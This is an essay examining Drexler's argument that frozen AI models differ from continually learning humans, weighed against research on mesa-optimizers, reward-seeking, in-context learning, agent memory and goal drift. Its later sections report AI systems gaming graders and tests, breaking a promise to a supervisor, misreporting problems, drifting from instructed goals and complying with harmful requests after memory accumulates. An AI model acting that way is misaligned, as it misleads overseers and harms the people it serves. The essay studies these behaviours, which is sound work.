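# Drexler's contrast between fixed trained AI systems and continually learning human minds

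## What difference does Drexler see between AI systems and human minds?

People can't help learning while they act. A translator who works through a contract, for example, learns a few more legal terms. Developers usually train an AI system and test it before they put it to work, and it need not change after that. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) used this difference in a long argument against the usual picture of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

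K. Eric Drexler, an engineer who first became known for work on nanotechnology, wrote the report at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He wrote it as a series of shared documents between 2016 and 2018, largely in response to discussions among people working on AI safety. Many of them pictured superintelligence as a unitary agent, a single persistent system that learns, plans and acts in pursuit of its own goals, and that becomes more intelligent by improving itself. In *Superintelligence*, Drexler's colleague, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), described a scenario in which a "seed AI" that is clever enough and easy enough to modify creates a smarter version of itself. That version creates a smarter one still, and each round takes less time than the one before, until the process ends in radical superintelligence within weeks or even hours.

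Drexler's alternative is comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, such as translating a book, steering a car or designing an aircraft part. One such service is developing new AI services, and Drexler holds that an open-ended ability to do this already amounts to general intelligence, even if no single system could do everything. Agents still exist, as products for particular jobs. AI research also speeds up as AI takes over more of its tasks, but the improvement is in the technology as a whole. All of this depends on separating a system's development from its use.

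### Training, testing, release, replacement

A modern translation model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, developers feed in a sentence whose translation they already have, compare the output with the correct version, and adjust the weights so that the error would be slightly smaller next time. They repeat this millions of times. (For some tasks developers instead use reinforcement learning, in which a score replaces the correct answer and the weights shift to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.) They then test the network on sentences that were not in the training data and release it if it does well enough. Once the model is deployed, customers put text in and get text out while the weights stay the same, so it is called a fixed, or frozen, model. Its developers may collect its mistakes, train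 a successor on them, test the successor and switch the customers over, which improves the service without changing any model while it is in use.

Drexler's favourite example is translation. In a talk with the same title as the report, Drexler (2018) described a translation system as a function from one string of characters to another. Such a system could draw on superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and human motives, all of which helps with translating books, and still do nothing except return text. Fixed weights also have the practical benefit that customers get the same version the developers tested.

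### Two meanings of "intelligent"

Drexler thinks that the standard definitions of superintelligence hide this arrangement. The earliest comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, finished in 1964, as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Bostrom's 2009 essay requires a machine to be far better than the most capable people "in every significant cognitive domain", and Wikipedia quotes a similar, later definition from him. These definitions all start from what a very accomplished adult can do and extend it.

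Drexler points out that people use the word "intelligent" in two senses. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly, even if the child can't yet do anything especially well, and we call an expert intelligent for solving hard problems, regardless of how fast the expert is still learning. Drexler calls the first learning capacity and the second competence. They are so closely linked in people that we don't need to separate them in everyday speech, but he argues that confusing them leads to mistakes about AI. Competence doesn't always bring continued learning; if it did, every capable system would keep changing, and developers could not rely on test results from a few days earlier. Learning capacity doesn't guarantee competence either. A brilliant learner who has never studied chemistry knows no chemistry, and even an ideally general learning method needs data, time and computing power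 for each subject.

Judging by I. J. Good's paper, the complaint about definitions seems only partly fair to him and Bostrom. Good's definition requires a machine to beat people at all intellectual activities, and these include learning, though a reader can easily miss that. He expected his machine to learn from experience through positive and negative reinforcement, and thought that teaching it would be like teaching a child. But his argument for an "intelligence explosion" depends only on the machine's competence. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could, without changing itself, design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good mentions a machine that improves itself "out of all recognition" only as a fallback, in case a machine refuses to design its own replacement. Drexler's picture of stable systems that build other stable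 systems is therefore closer to Good's than the complaint implies.

### The four contrasts

Drexler sets out the contrast in a table with four aspects. On *performance and learning*, he describes people as "unified" and AI systems as "separable". The human translator in the opening example learns while working, whereas the translation model handles its millionth contract with the same weights as its first. An AI system can also learn without acting. A large language model, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots, gets most of its knowledge by predicting the next word in existing text, before it has performed a task for anyone.

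Drexler also sees a difference in the *nature of experience*, which is individual and sequential in people but aggregated and parallel in machines. A human driver learns from one road at a time and gains nothing from a near miss in another city. Developers of self-driving cars can pool recordings from a whole fleet, potentially millions of miles a day in Drexler's example, and train one new version on all of them.

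Drexler calls *learning from experience* "inherent" in people and "optional" in AI systems. This overlaps with the point about performance, and I think it is useful mainly for raising the question of who decides what is learned. A translation company can train its next model on every correction that customers send in, use only those from professional translators, or delete them all. A human translator who gets an insulting correction will remember it whether or not remembering it helps.

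*Knowledge transfer* between people requires instruction and study, which take years for a surgeon, whereas a machine can download what another machine has learned. Bostrom made the same observation in 2009, when he wrote that each copy of an artificial intellect could start with everything its predecessors knew. Drexler and the people he criticises agree on this point.

In the table's entries for AI systems, "separable" and "optional" describe what developers can do. Drexler adds that separation is already standard practice. This needs little argument, since anyone can see how companies release models, but his claims about human minds are less obvious.

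### The expert who forms no new memories

Drexler argues that even people can remain competent without continuing to learn. He imagines a brilliant scientist who can no longer form long-term memories, because of a drug or a neurological defect, but who still solves hard problems and whom we would still call intelligent. Neurologists call this condition anterograde amnesia. The AI paper *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) also compares language models, which stay largely static after deployment, to patients with anterograde amnesia, but it treats the models' inability to keep learning as a defect to repair.

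Drexler's scientist is hypothetical, but psychologists have studied real patients for decades. The most famous is H.M. In 1953, a surgeon treating his severe epilepsy removed much of the inner part of both temporal lobes, and afterwards he could hardly retain a new fact or event. Yet Squire and Wixted (2011) report that he showed no general intellectual loss, and that his scores on tests of vocabulary, comprehension and general information did not change significantly over the next 48 years. His case is good support for Drexler because he kept his old competence while gaining very little new factual knowledge.

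H.M. was not an expert in anything, so a patient known as LSJ is a closer match. She was a professional illustrator and an accomplished amateur musician before encephalitis destroyed nearly all of her hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that is central to memory. *Profound loss of general knowledge in retrograde amnesia* describes her general intellect, vocabulary and spatial abilities as largely intact, and she kept many of her musical abilities. But she could not name the composer of any of 61 famous classical excerpts, and she did no better than chance when choosing from three names. She lost old knowledge as well as the ability to add to it, so her case fits Drexler's thought experiment less neatly.

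A bigger difficulty is that these patients went on learning. In an experiment that the psychologist Brenda Milner reported in 1962, H.M. traced the outline of a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. He got faster and made fewer errors over three days of practice, although he had no memory of the earlier sessions. *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff’s Syndrome* describes an experiment in which nine patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, another cause of severe amnesia, learned to keep a stylus on a moving target and retained the skill. *New Learning of Music after Bilateral Medial Temporal Lobe Damage* reports that LSJ learned new music. With enough repetition, H.M. even learned some facts, and could draw an accurate floor plan of a house he had moved into five years after his operation. Hippocampal tissue that the surgeon left behind may explain some of H.M.'s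 learning, but that explanation is much less plausible for LSJ.

Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, dispute the usual reading of H.M.'s case. They argue that a skill includes knowing what to do as well as doing it precisely, and that H.M. improved only in precision. They may be right about the word "skill", but this makes little difference to the comparison with AI. Greater precision is still a lasting change caused by practice, and a fixed model undergoes no such change. An amnesic patient who has lost one kind of learning is therefore a poor comparison for a fixed model, whose weights do not change at all.

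These results fit a broader theory that the brain has a fast and a slow learning system. *EPS mid-career prize*, a review of how people learn words, explains why two systems are useful: when someone teaches a trained artificial network a single new word, the quick change in its weights can overwrite other words that depend on the same weights. According to the theory, the brain avoids this problem because the hippocampus rapidly records individual episodes and keeps them distinct, while the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, slowly extracts what many episodes have in common. In the model from *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, the hippocampus reactivates stored experiences and the neocortex gradually learns from them. The division is not clear-cut, however, and *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* points to work in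 which people pick up general structure within minutes, apparently with help from the hippocampus.

"Unified" is thus a fair description of a healthy person as a whole, but not of the brain. Several systems do the learning, damage can remove one and spare another, and some of the learning from an experience happens after the experience is over. This delayed learning resembles a developer logging data now and training on it later, except that it happens inside one person's head and the person can't stop it. "Inherent" is more accurate, since even patients with severe memory loss kept changing through practice. Their cases make the contrast with a fixed model sharper than Drexler's own example of an amnesic expert does. None of this affects his claim about AI, which rests on how developers build software.

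### Later versions of the contrast

Drexler has restated the idea at least twice in a series of online essays. *Why intelligence isn't a thing* probably dates from early 2024, since its notes list research from that January as recent. In it he names anterograde amnesia and writes that an adult with the condition might show great expertise "yet learn nothing". This claim is stronger than the 2019 version, in which the expert forms no long-term memories, and the patients described above are evidence against it.

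*Framework for a Hypercapable World* appeared around the turn of 2026, about two years into the series. Drexler still uses the child and the adult, still describes training as coming before deployment, and still says that a frozen model is stable because it performs without modifying itself. The technology has changed a good deal, and his examples have moved from specialised translators to general language models and systems that combine several models. He also says more about learning, which developers can pool, filter and audit.

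In this version, Drexler claims only that developers can keep learning and action separate "wherever it is useful". He grants in a note that intelligent machines could come to resemble people in their motivations and in learning spontaneously. As in 2019, he rejects the assumption that every sufficiently intelligent machine must do so.

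## How does the contrast count against superintelligence as a single agent?

Drexler argues from this contrast that superintelligence need not be a single agent. In people, competence comes with continued learning, an unbroken life and goals of their own. Machine learning lets developers build competence without these other traits. A highly competent system can therefore stay unchanged while a separate, increasingly automated development process produces its successor. If that process can produce a system for any task, AI as a whole can become generally capable without being a unitary agent.

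This works well as an argument about what is possible. Most of the disagreement is over how much we can infer from it about the systems people will actually build.

### Why people come as a package

Drexler's Future of Humanity Institute report traces the package to evolution. Minds evolved to guide organisms through life, so everything an animal needs for survival has to come together in one body. A table in the report compares evolved systems with engineered ones, and these rows cover more than learning and copying:

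| | Evolved systems | Engineered AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Separate organisms | Components that work together |
| Source of new abilities | Gradual evolution | Research and development |
| Skills required | Those needed to live | Those needed for the task |
| Measure of success | Reproduction | Usefulness |
| Changing itself | Necessary | Optional |
| Continuing to exist | Necessary | Optional |
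| Acting on the wider world | Necessary | Optional |

The bottom three rows matter most for the argument. A fox that stops acting soon starves, but a translation model can sit unused on a disk for a year, run for two seconds and then sit unused again without getting worse at translating.

AI safety researchers know that machines needn't have human feelings, and many of them model an advanced AI as a rational agent, which has goals and chooses the action it expects to serve them best. Drexler thinks this model is still partly based on humans. The rational agent began as an idealised human decision-maker. Researchers removed human values and limits but kept a mind's job in an animal, deciding what to do next. Drexler calls this job a "mind-shaped slot", and a system that proves theorems or translates books doesn't have to fill it.

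The model's origin doesn't settle whether it fits machines, and some may fit it very well. But Drexler also gives a more technical reason why rationality alone implies little. According to a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, if an agent's choices meet certain consistency conditions, there is a function U that gives each outcome a number, and the agent always chooses the action with the highest expected value of U. The theorem leaves open what U contains, so a very rational AI need not be steering the world towards anything. A system that never does anything meets the conditions, and so does one that acts only once, since it can't contradict itself. For a translation system, U could score the current sentence and ignore everything that happens afterwards.

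Drexler uses the same point to limit Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to share intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. Drexler accepts this for goals that extend indefinitely into the future. A system whose job is over once it finishes a sentence gains nothing from acquiring a data centre. But it can be hard to say where a job ends. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking, around 1990, that even the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could justify turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. Although chess is a narrow subject, "best possible" sets no limit on time or resources, and a safe task needs those limits as well as a narrow subject.

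### From possible to likely

Drexler grants that others have argued persuasively that mind-like superintelligence is an attractor, meaning that many paths of development lead to it, whether or not anyone intends it. He answers that such systems occupy only part of a much larger space of capable systems. That may be true, but the size of that part is a poor guide to how many developers will end up building mind-like systems.

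Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who discussed these ideas with Drexler several times, expects developers to end up with agents. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Ngo points out that humans, our only example of general intelligence, are individuals who pursue open-ended goals. This is better evidence if AI progress comes mainly from semi-random search with a lot of computing power, which resembles evolution, than if it comes from careful design. In the history of technology, by contrast, people have mostly done complicated things by combining specialised tools. But no earlier technology could do every human task, so I doubt that either comparison settles much.

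In 2023, Drexler reviewed his report section by section in light of general language models and made substantial concessions. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas a single language model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. He had also argued that packing such varied abilities into one system would be needlessly complicated, and he now accepted that this argument had lost much, though not all, of its force. He thought that general agents might be easier to build than he had expected, and that people would probably build them even though AI services had made them less valuable. He also warned that a language model can become a system with dangerous plans by playing the part of one.

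Separate services remain possible, and Drexler still saw no persuasive case for preferring a powerful unitary agent. But he had given up much of one argument for expecting developers to agree with him.

### A fixed model can still have a goal

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) explains why fixing a model's weights doesn't stop it from planning.

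Hubinger and colleagues distinguish between what a system is optimised for and what it optimises. People design bottle caps to keep water in, but a bottle cap doesn't search for ways to do that. They define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training is an optimiser because it searches for good weights. It may also produce a network that is itself an optimiser, which predicts the results of different plans and picks the one it scores highest. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer. Nobody writes its objective, and training keeps whatever objective led to good results.

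Their example is a system that learns to navigate mazes and gets a reward for reaching a door. All the doors in training are red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. If someone later puts the system in a maze with blue doors and red objects, it may use its navigation skill to reach the objects instead of the doors.

Hubinger and colleagues point out that once training has finished, the network's output no longer depends on the training objective, only on what is inside the network. This seems to me the most damaging point for Drexler's argument, because a system with fixed weights can be stable without being safe, since the weights preserve a mistaken goal as reliably as a skill.

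Why would training produce a planner instead of a large collection of habits? The paper offers a toy model. Suppose a system will face N kinds of situation, each of which calls for a completely different approach, and training has a budget P. It can spend an amount f(x) on building a general ability to search, of strength x, and divide the rest among the N situations as ready-made habits. The total effort available in any one situation is then

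(P − f(x))/N + x

As the number of kinds of situation, N, grows, each one gets a smaller share of the habits, while the ability to search applies fully in all of them. If each unit of search took ten units of training, for example, habits alone would do better with fewer than ten kinds of situation. With more than ten, it would be better to build as much search as the available training allowed.

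On this reasoning, Hubinger and colleagues suggest that building many separate AI services with narrow tasks might make mesa-optimizers less likely, which supports Drexler's proposal. But a general language model faces a very wide variety of situations, so the shift towards general models weakens this protection as well. Their paper is theoretical, and they say it would be hard to tell whether a given network is running a search. It is easier to test from the outside whether training has given a model something that works like a goal.

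### Do trained systems seek reward?

In reinforcement learning, rewards guide the changes to the weights during training, and the trained system then does its job without receiving any. Drexler thinks people who discuss AI risk sometimes confuse the training process with its product by treating the trained system as something that wants reward. When DeepMind trained agents on several Atari games, its researchers had to keep adjusting the scores from different games to turn them into useful training signals, which would be odd if the scores measured something of value to the agents. Training also pools the experience of many copies, so a copy doesn't learn from "its own" rewards.

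Drexler is right that reward during training doesn't imply a desire for reward afterwards, but it doesn't rule one out either. The approval of the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs, could play the same role as the colour of the doors, since approval goes along with success throughout training.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint project of OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. A model that aims to please its grader and a model that does what its developers intend will behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so the researchers changed what the models "believed" about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos, in which the grader prefers one thing and OpenAI's leadership,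 for instance, prefers the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the two copies then behave differently, the difference shows whose preferences the model follows.

Both parties have to appear in the documents because, in early trials with only one, models tended to infer that everyone else wanted the same thing. The researchers checked the method on three models they had trained to please the user, the grader or the leadership. It generally identified the right party but did poorly on the user-pleasing model.

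They then applied it to four successive versions of OpenAI's o3 language model, all from one reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a particular file-editing tool, and then can't finish its coding task without it. When the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, a late version broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% when the preferences were swapped. For an early version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training. The late version already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents, and its behaviour changed only when it learned that the grader wanted honesty.

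The results were similar for harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the pull towards the grader grew during training, while conflicts between other parties showed much less change. The increase was clear on some tasks and doubtful on others.

These results come from a single training run and mostly from short, simple tasks, and they don't show how o3 behaved after safety training. Højmark and colleagues also define reward-seeking broadly, to include any model whose behaviour depends on its beliefs about what a grader rewards, whether approval is its final aim or a means to something else. Drexler could still say that none of these models wants reward the way people want money. But the late version acted to satisfy a grader even in tests with no training under way and no reward to collect. It now looks wrong to say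 as a general rule that trained systems don't seek reward, though it still looks right that they needn't. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes more everyday cases, in which current AIs write the answers to test cases straight into their programs or play down problems in their work.

Drexler thought reinforcement learning could still be dangerous despite his distinction. His example is a system with internet access and the objective of maximising the flow of money into certain accounts. It could bet on a fall in prices and then cause one by crashing a power grid.

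### Many services or one agent?

Even if every model were fixed and none had a worrying goal, the models and the process that replaces them might still learn and act as a whole. This would be a bit like a company, which can pursue profit for a century while all its employees come and go.

Ngo expects AI services to be combined because that is more efficient. Once a chief executive can't improve on one AI's strategy or on another AI's execution of it, there isn't much reason to keep the executive. The two AIs then form a combined system, and its owners may well tell it to maximise shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

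Ngo also asks what would coordinate the services. An overseer that combines them for unfamiliar tasks would need broad knowledge of the world and have to follow complex plans for a long time. If it had goals of its own, it would also have every service it needed to carry them out. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer from bounded services too, in which case they disagree about whether bounded services could compete with a system trained as a whole. Ngo doubts it, because many tasks are hard to divide into separate parts. While writing the critique, for example, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it, and it isn't obvious how an "understanding" service and a "writing" service would share that work.

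Drexler's report argues that several rational agents don't automatically add up to one, since there is no standard way to merge their goals. They can also oppose each other usefully, as when one service proposes a plan and another looks for its flaws. A client who distrusts the proposer can ask the critic, but treating the two as a single agent assumes the client has no such option. Drexler adds that fixed functions can't collude because they can't negotiate or adapt to each other's purposes. That claim now looks wrong, because two copies of a language model can negotiate by exchanging text while their weights stay fixed.

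The rest of the reply answers the claim that services *must* merge into one agent. Ngo, however, claims that people will merge them because merged systems perform better, and Drexler's report concedes that they could. The report also calls the unintended emergence of dangerous agent-like behaviour "a real concern". Separation does let people intervene between one version and the next, by running more tests, throwing out suspicious data or refusing the upgrade. That is an advantage over a system that changes itself continuously, as long as the people responsible use these opportunities.

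### Two lessons from evolution

In *The Resource Frame*, an essay revised in January 2026, Drexler restated his position by contrasting a "creature frame", in which people expect a powerful AI to behave like an animal with its own agenda, with a "resource frame", in which AI is a pool of capabilities for people to organise. Evolution selected whole organisms for survival and reproduction, whereas developers select weights, network designs, training methods and data by how well they work, and a system's own survival isn't one of the criteria. Drexler therefore doesn't expect a basic survival drive to appear by default.

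Drexler does expect AI systems to acquire goals in other ways. Language models learn from text written by people who want to live and gain power, and they can reproduce those patterns when the context calls for them. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour, and so can a design that maintains goals over time. He calls all this contingent agency, and thinks developers can correct it more easily than a drive around which the whole system was organised. He worries more about selection for pleasing people, which has already produced social media feeds that hold our attention and harm us. The o3 results fit this worry fairly well, except that the model learned to satisfy a grader instead of a person.

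Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superintelligence would lead to human extinction, draw a darker lesson from evolution. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they describe squirrels, which hoard nuts because they feel compelled to, not because they understand winter or want to pass on their genes. The compulsion was easier for evolution to produce than the understanding. Yudkowsky and Soares think training takes similar shortcuts, and suggest that chatbots flatter people because training reinforced flattery. They compare developers to natural selection because developers reinforce useful behaviour without knowing what inside the network produces it.

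The two sides disagree about evolution less than it seems. Drexler denies that AI will inherit an animal's drives, but Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires only that training leaves some drive that nobody chose. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they stress that the conditions behind human love and friendship are absent from AI training, and they see this as a reason to expect worse. But their argument about squirrels assumes that companies have already grown an AI that is "smart and persistent", and Drexler's main point is that companies don't have to grow one.

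The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, quotes Drexler on selection and takes his side. He argues that the word "goal" covers both the drives of evolved creatures, which persist in every context and come with an urge to survive, and the narrow, context-dependent targets of AI systems. He also denies that language models really deceive anyone, because a deployed model's future propagation doesn't depend on whether the deception works. This may be a sound use of the biological term, but a supervisor who relies on a model's promise can still be misled.

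Boudry and Simon Friederich's earlier paper *The Selfish Machine* compared AI to domesticated animals. Researchers replied in PNAS in 2026 that the comparison fails in an important respect. According to a summary by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they argue that breeders selected animals for traits that left human control intact, whereas developers will probably select AI for greater cognitive capacity, which may weaken that control.

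### What an existence claim can answer

In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler argues that the burden of proof falls mainly on his opponents, who have to show that every sufficiently capable AI will become a dangerous autonomous agent, while he only has to show that some designs stay bounded and steerable. He is right against anyone who really holds the universal claim. This matters because if every capable AI had to be an agent with its own goals, developers could only get those goals right or not build it.

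However, Ngo's critique concerns what developers are likely to build, so it doesn't depend on the universal claim. Showing that a safe system is possible may help developers choose one, but it doesn't show that they will. They also have to be able to recognise a safe system. A model that pleases its grader can pass the same tests as one that does what its developers intend, and freezing the weights afterwards preserves whichever model they trained.

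In 2019, Drexler said that AI services described both how developers already worked and how they ought to work. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, treats his recent writing as a way to help readers see what people could build, rather than strictly as prediction or prescription. The guide also lists important questions that he says little about. The first is when people would still want agents if they had plenty of powerful alternatives.

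## Can a deployed system learn while its weights stay fixed?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised Drexler's report in 2019, thought it missed the systems that worried people. Drexler describes reinforcement learning as ending before a system is deployed. Shah replied that the systems people worried about learn or plan while in use, and he saw several ways this could happen. Training might produce a system that has learned how to learn, developers might keep training a system while it is in use, or a system whose training is over might use an external memory to make plans.

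In a review two years later, Shah agreed more strongly with this objection. Shah liked Drexler's distinction between learning and competence and often used it, but didn't expect it to give much warning of danger. An AI that set out to take over the world wouldn't learn how through failed attempts that people would notice. If its plan called for engineering a pandemic, it could read genetics textbooks until it was confident the plan would work.

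Continued training changes the weights, so it removes the separation Drexler relies on. A learned ability to learn and an external memory are harder for his contrast to accommodate, because a system can have both while its weights stay fixed.

### Learning from the input

Suppose someone gives a language model a list of invented words with their meanings, then asks it to translate a sentence that uses them. The model can often do this, although the words were nowhere in its training data. This is called in-context learning, in which a model improves at a task because of its current input, without any change to its weights. If the person starts a new conversation without the list, the model can no longer translate the words.

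Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, gave an early and detailed account of how a model could learn while its weights stay fixed. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, turns each piece of its input into a list of numbers and updates these lists in a series of layers. To update a piece's list, an attention layer scores every other piece for relevance and adds up information from them in proportion to the scores. The weights determine how the layer calculates the scores and what information it passes on, but the scores also depend on the input.

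This turns out to be enough to imitate gradient descent, the series of small error-reducing steps that trains a network. A small example shows how. The input contains two solved problems, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and a new one: what goes with 3? The rule has the form y = wx, and the task is to find the slope w. An ordinary learning program could start with w = 0 and measure its error as half the sum of the squared mistakes:

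L(w) = ½[(w×1 − 2)² + (w×2 − 4)²]

At w = 0 the gradient of this error is −(2×1 + 4×2) = −10. One gradient descent step with a learning rate of 1/5 takes w from 0 to 2, so the program outputs 2 × 3 = 6.

A linear attention layer, a simplified kind that leaves out one normalising operation, never works out a slope. It multiplies the new number, 3, by the first number in each pair to get the scores, 3 and 6. It multiplies each score by the second number in the pair, adds the results, and scales the total by 1/5, a number built into its weights:

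1/5 × (2×1×3 + 4×2×3) = 1/5 × (6 + 24) = 6

These are the same multiplications in a different order. The learning program had to change w to get its answer, whereas the attention layer changed nothing. If the examples are (1, 3) and (2, 6) instead, the same layer with the same weights answers 9. (One step is enough here only because 1/5 happens to be the right size for these inputs. Other problems take several steps, which a network can carry out with several layers.)

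Von Oswald and colleagues worked out by hand which weights would make a layer carry out one step of gradient descent. They then trained a layer only to predict correctly on a stream of problems, each with a new random rule and usually ten examples. The trained layer made the same errors as one step of gradient descent, and its weights matched the ones they had worked out. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, borrowing Hubinger and colleagues' term, though this one only optimizes its fit to the examples it is given and doesn't pursue goals in the outside world.

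*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) later confirmed the result for the simple case, proving that a single linear attention layer can do no better on such problems than one step of gradient descent. For larger transformers, *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that they use a method that approaches the answer faster than plain gradient descent, and *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) suggests that they use a variant of gradient descent to classify items.

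Von Oswald and colleagues expected their finding to explain only a limited part of what full-sized language models do. According to *From Words to Numbers* (2024), GPT-4 and Claude 3 could learn both linear and more complicated functions from examples in the input, but researchers still disagreed about how far such models use gradient descent. Drexler's argument doesn't depend much on the answer. Whatever the mechanism, a fixed model can do something after reading its input that it couldn't do before, so Shah was right that training can produce a system that learns while it works.

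### From notes to lasting memory

A model loses what it learned from its input when the input is gone, unless something saves it. In an AI agent, a program runs a language model repeatedly, lets it use tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and adds the results to the input for the next step. This record serves as the agent's memory within one task, and the program can also save text for later tasks.

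*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) describes two ways for a deployed system to keep learning. SE-Agent, a coding agent, distils its attempts at a problem into general strategies, which it reads when it starts a new task. AgentNet stores records of successes and failures and inserts the relevant ones into the input for a new task. With either method, the agent as a whole can learn and retain what it learns without any need to change the weights.

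Stored text can also join short pieces of work into a long project. In a discussion of the 2019 summary, Shah imagined a plan maker that thinks for an hour and writes a plan, and a plan executor that reads an unfinished plan and carries out the next step. Each has a limited job, and Shah at first thought that the two together wouldn't pursue dangerous intermediate goals. Wei Dai asked what would stop the plan maker from producing a plan to cure cancer that involved deceiving anyone who might interfere. Shah accepted the point and suggested that the dangerous goals would then be in the plan instead of in the service. That should make them easier to deal with, since people can read the plan before the executor carries it out. But Dai pointed out that someone in a hurry could remove this review.

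Agents can already do fairly long pieces of work. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures this with a "time horizon", the working time a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, a 2025 model, a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. METR finds that horizons have grown exponentially, and this trend is more reliable than the exact number of hours. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times behind METR's estimates changed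 the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

These time horizons are evidence that agents learn during a task, but not that they learn from one task to the next. An agent with a two-hour horizon typically works for much less than two hours, because agents are several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Agents still have to learn as they work. METR gives the example of debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. But METR also explains that its tasks are self-contained, more like a job for a new hire than for someone who knows the project, and that the runs are independent of one another, so an agent doesn't have to remember earlier tasks.

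### Does a fixed model keep behaving the same way?

A model with fixed weights responds the same way to the same input, apart from some deliberate randomness. An agent's behavior can still change over time because its input includes its own history, which keeps growing.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, tested this in a simulated investment firm. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a model's input, set the agent's goal as either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News stories and emails from colleagues then pushed it towards the other goal for 30 simulated quarters, without ordering it to switch. The researchers compared the share of its available money that the agent put into suitable stocks with this pressure and without it. If the share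 fell from 80% to 60%, for example, the drift score was 0.2.

They ran each test 20 times on four models, and all of them drifted to some degree. When the system prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to pursue profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to reduce emissions. A more emphatic prompt reduced drift significantly in every case. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal over more than 100,000 tokens, or word fragments, in the hardest setting. Some of this drift looks more like persuasion, since a human fund manager who kept getting such emails might change course too. But the researchers also found a cause that is harder to justify, which is that models became more prone to continue patterns in their input as it grew longer.

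Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift* and found that nearly all of the drift was gone. They then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini, an older model that had already drifted for 30 steps. Each new model saw the original instructions and the full record, and continued for 10 steps. Several models that had kept to their goal on their own now followed the older model's example. Others seemed to recognise the right goal but failed to pursue it properly, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to it consistently.

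In another test, a model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote its system prompt to require lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, as if their past actions counted for more than their instructions. These models are more than a year old, and current ones may well do better. Longer histories also don't necessarily make drift steadily worse. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift in conversations levelled off and that simple reminders of the goal reduced it.

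Shao and colleagues' results are more troubling because they involve memory from ordinary, useful work. They let SE-Agent, running on the language model Qwen3-Coder-480B, collect strategies over three rounds of a standard set of software problems, then gave it harmful programming requests. With the same weights, it refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies and 54.4% with the strategies in its input. The share of requests that produced working harmful code or otherwise counted as successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. A customer would have the same problem whether the cause was the content of the strategies or just the presence of so much text about getting coding jobs done, which this comparison can't distinguish.

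The researchers also wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a made-up history of actions and feedback. In more than 60% of them, leading models of 2025 repeated what had earned good feedback, against the interests of the people they were supposed to serve. One medical agent, whose history showed good feedback for reassurance, told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. Because the researchers chose the histories, the 60% isn't an estimate of how often this would happen in practice. They did see similar behaviour when agents built up histories in simulated conversations.

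Customers get the same weights the developers tested, but this is less of an advantage when the system also has a memory. If the developers tested the model with an empty memory and a customer's copy has a year of notes, nobody has tested that combination.

### Memory without a self

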